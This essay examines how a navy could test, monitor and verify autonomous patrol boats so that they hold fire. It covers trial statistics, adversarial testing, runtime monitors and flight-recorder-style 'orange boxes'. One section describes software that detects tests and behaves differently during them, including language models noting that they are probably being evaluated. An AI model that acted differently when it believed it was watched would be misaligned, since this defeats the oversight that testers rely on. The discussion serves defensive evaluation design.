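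A bad boat can also pass if it is tested enough times. A boat with a true rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 5 percent chance of passing a 2,995-trial test. If its developers make a trivial change after each failure and try again, it has a 51 percent chance of passing within 14 attempts. The navy should therefore see the results of every attempt.

### Why simulated trials count for less

Only a simulator can run so many trials cheaply, but simulated trials are rarely independent. Developers might make 3,000 trials by varying the light and waves 100 times in each of 30 recorded encounters. If the software responds mainly to how the small boat approaches, which the variations leave unchanged, the navy has closer to 30 independent trials. Thirty trials without a forbidden shot show only that the rate of such shots is below about 10 percent. And if the autonomous boat never fires a forbidden shot in any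 of the 3,000, the navy can't tell from the results how strongly its errors would cluster.

Random sampling can also miss rare conditions. Suppose 1 contact in 100 is an unlit boat at night, and the patrol boat wrongly shoots at 5 percent of these but at no others. Its overall error rate is 1 in 2,000, so it has a 22 percent chance of completing 3,000 random trials without a wrongful shot. The navy would then approve a machine that shoots at one unlit boat in twenty. The navy should set a minimum number of trials for each dangerous condition.

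Simulators also contain only what their designers thought of. A real fisherman may do something that isn't in the script, such as panicking, arguing with his crew or cutting the engine too late. If the same company builds the simulator and the boat's software, both may contain the same mistaken idea of how fishermen behave. Trials at sea with remote-controlled boats and dummies can check the simulator's predictions, but 3,000 trials would take 300 days at ten a day.

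A cheaper option is to send the boats on ordinary patrols with their guns disconnected and record every command to fire. At 10,000 contacts a year, the fleet would collect 3,000 in under four months, with real fishermen in real weather. But hardly any of the contacts would be attackers, so these patrols would reveal little about whether the boats protect people.

### When people are under attack

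Directive 3000.09 says that minimising failures does not mean reaching the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". A patrol boat with a broken gun would pass all 3,000 trials above, so the navy also needs to test whether the boat fires when someone attacks a crewed ship or people in the water.

A shot that comes too late should count as a miss. If the boat responds in time in all 299 of 299 independent trials, the navy can be 95 percent confident that the boat would fail to protect people in fewer than 1 attack in 100. The navy should jam the boat's radio in some of these trials, because attackers probably would.

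The navy should set the pass marks for forbidden shots and missed attacks together, because developers can easily improve one result by worsening the other. A boat that is slower to recognise danger to people fires fewer forbidden shots but misses more attacks, and a boat that is quicker to shoot does the reverse. Only better perception or more time to decide is likely to improve both. Boats that always patrol alone will rarely need to protect people, so the navy can concentrate on forbidden shots when testing them.

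### Deliberate tricks and software that recognises a test

The directive requires weapons to work against adversaries who adapt, so some testers should play the enemy. They should try both to get past the boat and to make it shoot innocent people. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, US Senator Gallego (2026) warned that the United States could lose access to bases abroad because of incidents involving autonomous weapons, so adversaries have a reason to cause such incidents.

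These adversarial tests find faults but cannot measure how common they are, because testers choose the worst cases they can think of. The tests should therefore not be counted among the 3,000 random trials. Testers should add each trick that works to a permanent set of tests for later versions. They should also keep some scenarios secret from developers, who may otherwise fix the known cases without fixing the underlying weakness.

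Software can also behave differently when it detects a test. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and cut their pollution until it ended. This behaviour can also arise by accident. The biologist Charles Ofria wanted to stop simulated organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he measured each mutant in a separate test environment and removed the faster ones. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and stop copying themselves there, while still copying quickly everywhere else. Developers of large language models have also found that a model's output during an evaluation sometimes includes a statement that the model is probably being tested.

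A patrol boat's software could learn to behave differently in tests than on patrol without any intention to deceive. If developers penalised forbidden shots only in simulations with calm water and perfect satellite positioning, the software might learn to hold fire only in those conditions. Testers can run the same encounter with and without those conditions and compare the results. On patrols with the gun disconnected, the software should still receive a signal that the gun is loaded and ready. A hand-written firing constraint has an advantage because engineers can prove that its decision does not depend on anything that would reveal a test, although its inputs could still differ if the perception software recognised the test.

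### Monitoring and updates

A runtime monitor is software that checks during a patrol whether the conditions assumed in testing still hold. It might detect that two cameras' images don't match, that a lens is dirty, or that the firing constraint has stopped responding. For a patrol boat on its own, the safe response to any of these faults is to disconnect the gun. If people depend on the boat, the monitor should alert them and give them control of the gun. Otherwise, attackers could disarm the boat by shining a laser at its cameras. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists this kind of safeguard, which it calls runtime assurance, among its testing methods, along with adversarial and continuous testing.

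Once the boats are in service, the navy should review every shot that the constraint blocks. Blocked shots should be much more common than forbidden ones, and they show where the next forbidden shot might come from. After a single forbidden shot, the navy should disarm every boat running the same software until investigators understand the cause. A year of 10,000 ambiguous contacts without a forbidden shot would be better evidence than the original trials, and would put the rate of forbidden shots below about 3 in 10,000.

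But that evidence applies only to the software version the boats were running. A navy that updated its software every month would need about 36,000 trials a year to keep showing a rate below 1 in 1,000. Leaving the constraint unchanged can save some work, because the proof about it remains valid. But new perception software changes the constraint's inputs, so the complete boat needs testing again.

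Directive 3000.09 requires tests after each change to confirm that critical safety features still work. It singles out new operating states, such as a "return fire" mode, and changes in how the system moves between states, which may require retesting the whole system. It also requires monitoring for changes in the surroundings that make more testing necessary. For the patrol boat, that could be a new fishing season or a trend toward faster engines. But the directive also calls for developers to be able to reprogram a weapon quickly to correct faults, and quick corrections leave less time for retesting.

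### Testing rules and offices in the United States

The directive requires "rigorous" verification and "realistic" testing. Tests must provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon works as intended, but the directive does not say how much confidence is sufficient. Scharre (2023) noted that the previous version said "ensure" instead. The newer wording is more accurate, since no number of trials can guarantee that a weapon will work as intended. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) still described these testing requirements as current policy in March 2026.

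The patrol boat would need this testing even if it qualified for the exemption for weapons that defend unmanned vessels, because that exemption removes only the senior review. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review for urgent military need, but the waiver does not cover testing, which is in a separate section. Human Rights Watch (2023) called such waivers a loophole and quoted a Pentagon spokesperson as saying in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review. Congress has since passed a provision on notification of waivers, according to the entry *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

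A bigger weakness may be that the navy could approve its own tests of a boat it wants. The Pentagon's independent test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, approves test plans only for major programmes and others chosen for its oversight, and a cheap patrol boat might be neither. In May 2025 Hegseth also ordered the office to cut its staff to 46, about half the previous number. The administration then proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds, according to Liang (2026) in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

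Liang also describes a Senate committee's draft defence bill that would make the same office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected in realistic conditions. The draft largely follows Coons and Reed's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*. It would write the directive's review process into law, set testing criteria, and create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The House version was less specific and left more to the Pentagon.

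The White House memorandum of June 2026 pushes for faster adoption but also for more testing. It gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing national security AI, and called for an AI test range if Congress funds one. Officials can keep the methods secret, so outsiders may never learn whether they include anything like a forbidden-shot test. The memorandum also directs agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval, which should at least prevent a supplier from changing a tested boat unannounced.

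Gallego asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if its revision of Directive 3000.09 compressed testing. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that the memorandum reversed several oversight requirements from the Biden administration. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* points out that the memorandum's annual reviews are the directive's first fixed revision cycle. These reviews could keep the testing rules up to date or weaken them a little each year. Hegseth separately ordered the creation of a single manager for unmanned systems who reports directly to the Pentagon's leadership (Williams, *Under new management*, 2026), and whoever tests the patrol boat should not work for that manager.

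DARPA's ASIMOV programme (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values) comes closest to the testing described here. In 2024 DARPA gave seven organisations contracts to develop ways of measuring how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous system is to handle it. DARPA said the programme would not build weapons. A scale of difficulty would help the navy check that its 3,000 scenarios were not mostly easy ones, but it would not show how often a particular boat fails to follow a particular order.

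### The orange box

After a real shooting, investigators need to know what the machine detected. Leys proposed an "orange box" rule, named after the flight recorders on airliners. Before an autonomous weapon fires in anticipatory self-defence, it would have to preserve all the data behind its decision and send as much as possible to a friendly system. Leys thinks sending the data should be fairly easy because most of these weapons will be networked.

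If a patrol boat explodes, the wreckage may sink in deep water or be picked up by the attackers, so the evidence may be lost unless the boat has already sent it. Leys wrote the rule for machines that fire, but a boat that holds fire needs it just as much, so the draft order has the patrol boat transmit throughout the encounter. If someone jams the link, the boat could store the recording in a capsule that floats free when the boat sinks, like those on newer merchant ships. A failed transmission should not stop the boat from firing when people's lives depend on it.

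The recorded data may not fully explain the software's reasoning, so Leys assumes only that the recording will be of some use. A separate firing constraint makes the recording more useful because it can record which permitted reason for firing it found, such as a hostile act, and which sensor reported it. If the software mistakes a flare for gunfire, investigators will have the picture of the flare, though they may not learn why the software made the mistake.

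The data could also reveal hacking. Leys suggests that nearby machines could compare a machine's reports with their own observations and destroy that machine if the two differ. For patrol boats, disconnecting the gun would be safer, since the difference might come from a faulty sensor. Leys adds that the data could help a state prove that hackers controlled a machine that fired first. However, a government could forge the recording to support a false claim of hacking.

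The boat could make forgery harder by sending a neutral body a cryptographic fingerprint every few seconds, a short code calculated from the recording. Anyone who later received the recording could check it against these codes. This would not stop a government from feeding false data into the recorder or withholding a recording that embarrassed it. The Senate draft would require autonomous weapons to keep records of target-selection data and logic, which is part of what Leys wants, but it might not cover an encounter in which the boat never selected a target.

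### Could an opponent verify the rule?

All this testing could persuade the navy that its boats will hold fire, but an opponent would have much less evidence. Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't rely on an examination of a patrol boat's software, because the navy could replace it an hour after they left. Switching a weapon from one setting to another may leave no visible sign. Tan notes that some weapons in service are capable of full autonomy and are semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy.

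Some computer chips can report which software they are running. But the opponent would have to trust the chips, and the navy would have to reveal enough about the software to make the report meaningful, which could help attackers find the software's weaknesses. An outsider can easily check the rule only if the boat has no gun.

A government could instead declare publicly that its unmanned boats will not use lethal force merely to save themselves. In 2018 the United States opposed new international standards for autonomous weapons, arguing that technology would soon make the standards obsolete, and preferred that states exchange information about their practices. That objection hardly applies to a hold-fire declaration, which can say what a boat will not do without describing its technology. Breaking the promise would embarrass the government, but an opponent may not believe it because the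 government gives up almost nothing by making it.

A declaration also has to reach the people who need it. During the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962, American warships dropped practice depth charges to make the Soviet submarine B-59 surface. Washington had told Moscow what the charges meant, but the message apparently never reached the submarine. Leys recounts that its crew had been out of contact for two days and thought the Americans were trying to kill them. They had a nuclear torpedo, but the second-in-command, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to agree to fire it. Fishermen who have never heard of the hold-fire rule could misread a patrol boat's warnings just as badly.

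Observed conduct is better evidence than a promise. If an opponent watches 300 independent encounters in which the boats hold fire, it can be 95 percent confident that they would fire in fewer than 1 in 100 similar ones. A boat that lets itself be sunk without firing is even stronger evidence, because a navy that was only pretending to follow the rule would probably have saved it. But the opponent cannot rule out a jammed gun, and the navy may load different software before a war. Leys relies mainly on self-interest for enforcement, arguing that outside condemnation will have little effect on a state that sees an advantage in breaking the rules. An opponent may therefore learn more from whether the navy can tolerate losing its boats than from anything the navy says.

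Hotlines can limit the damage when a boat fires by mistake. Under a 1972 agreement on incidents at sea, the American and Soviet navies met every year to discuss dangerous encounters. The American and Russian defence ministers spoke by phone the day after the Black Sea drone collision of March 2023. A month earlier, China had declined such a call after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. When the other side does answer, a navy that has killed four fishermen could admit it and send the orange box's recording as evidence within hours, before the other government decides how to respond.
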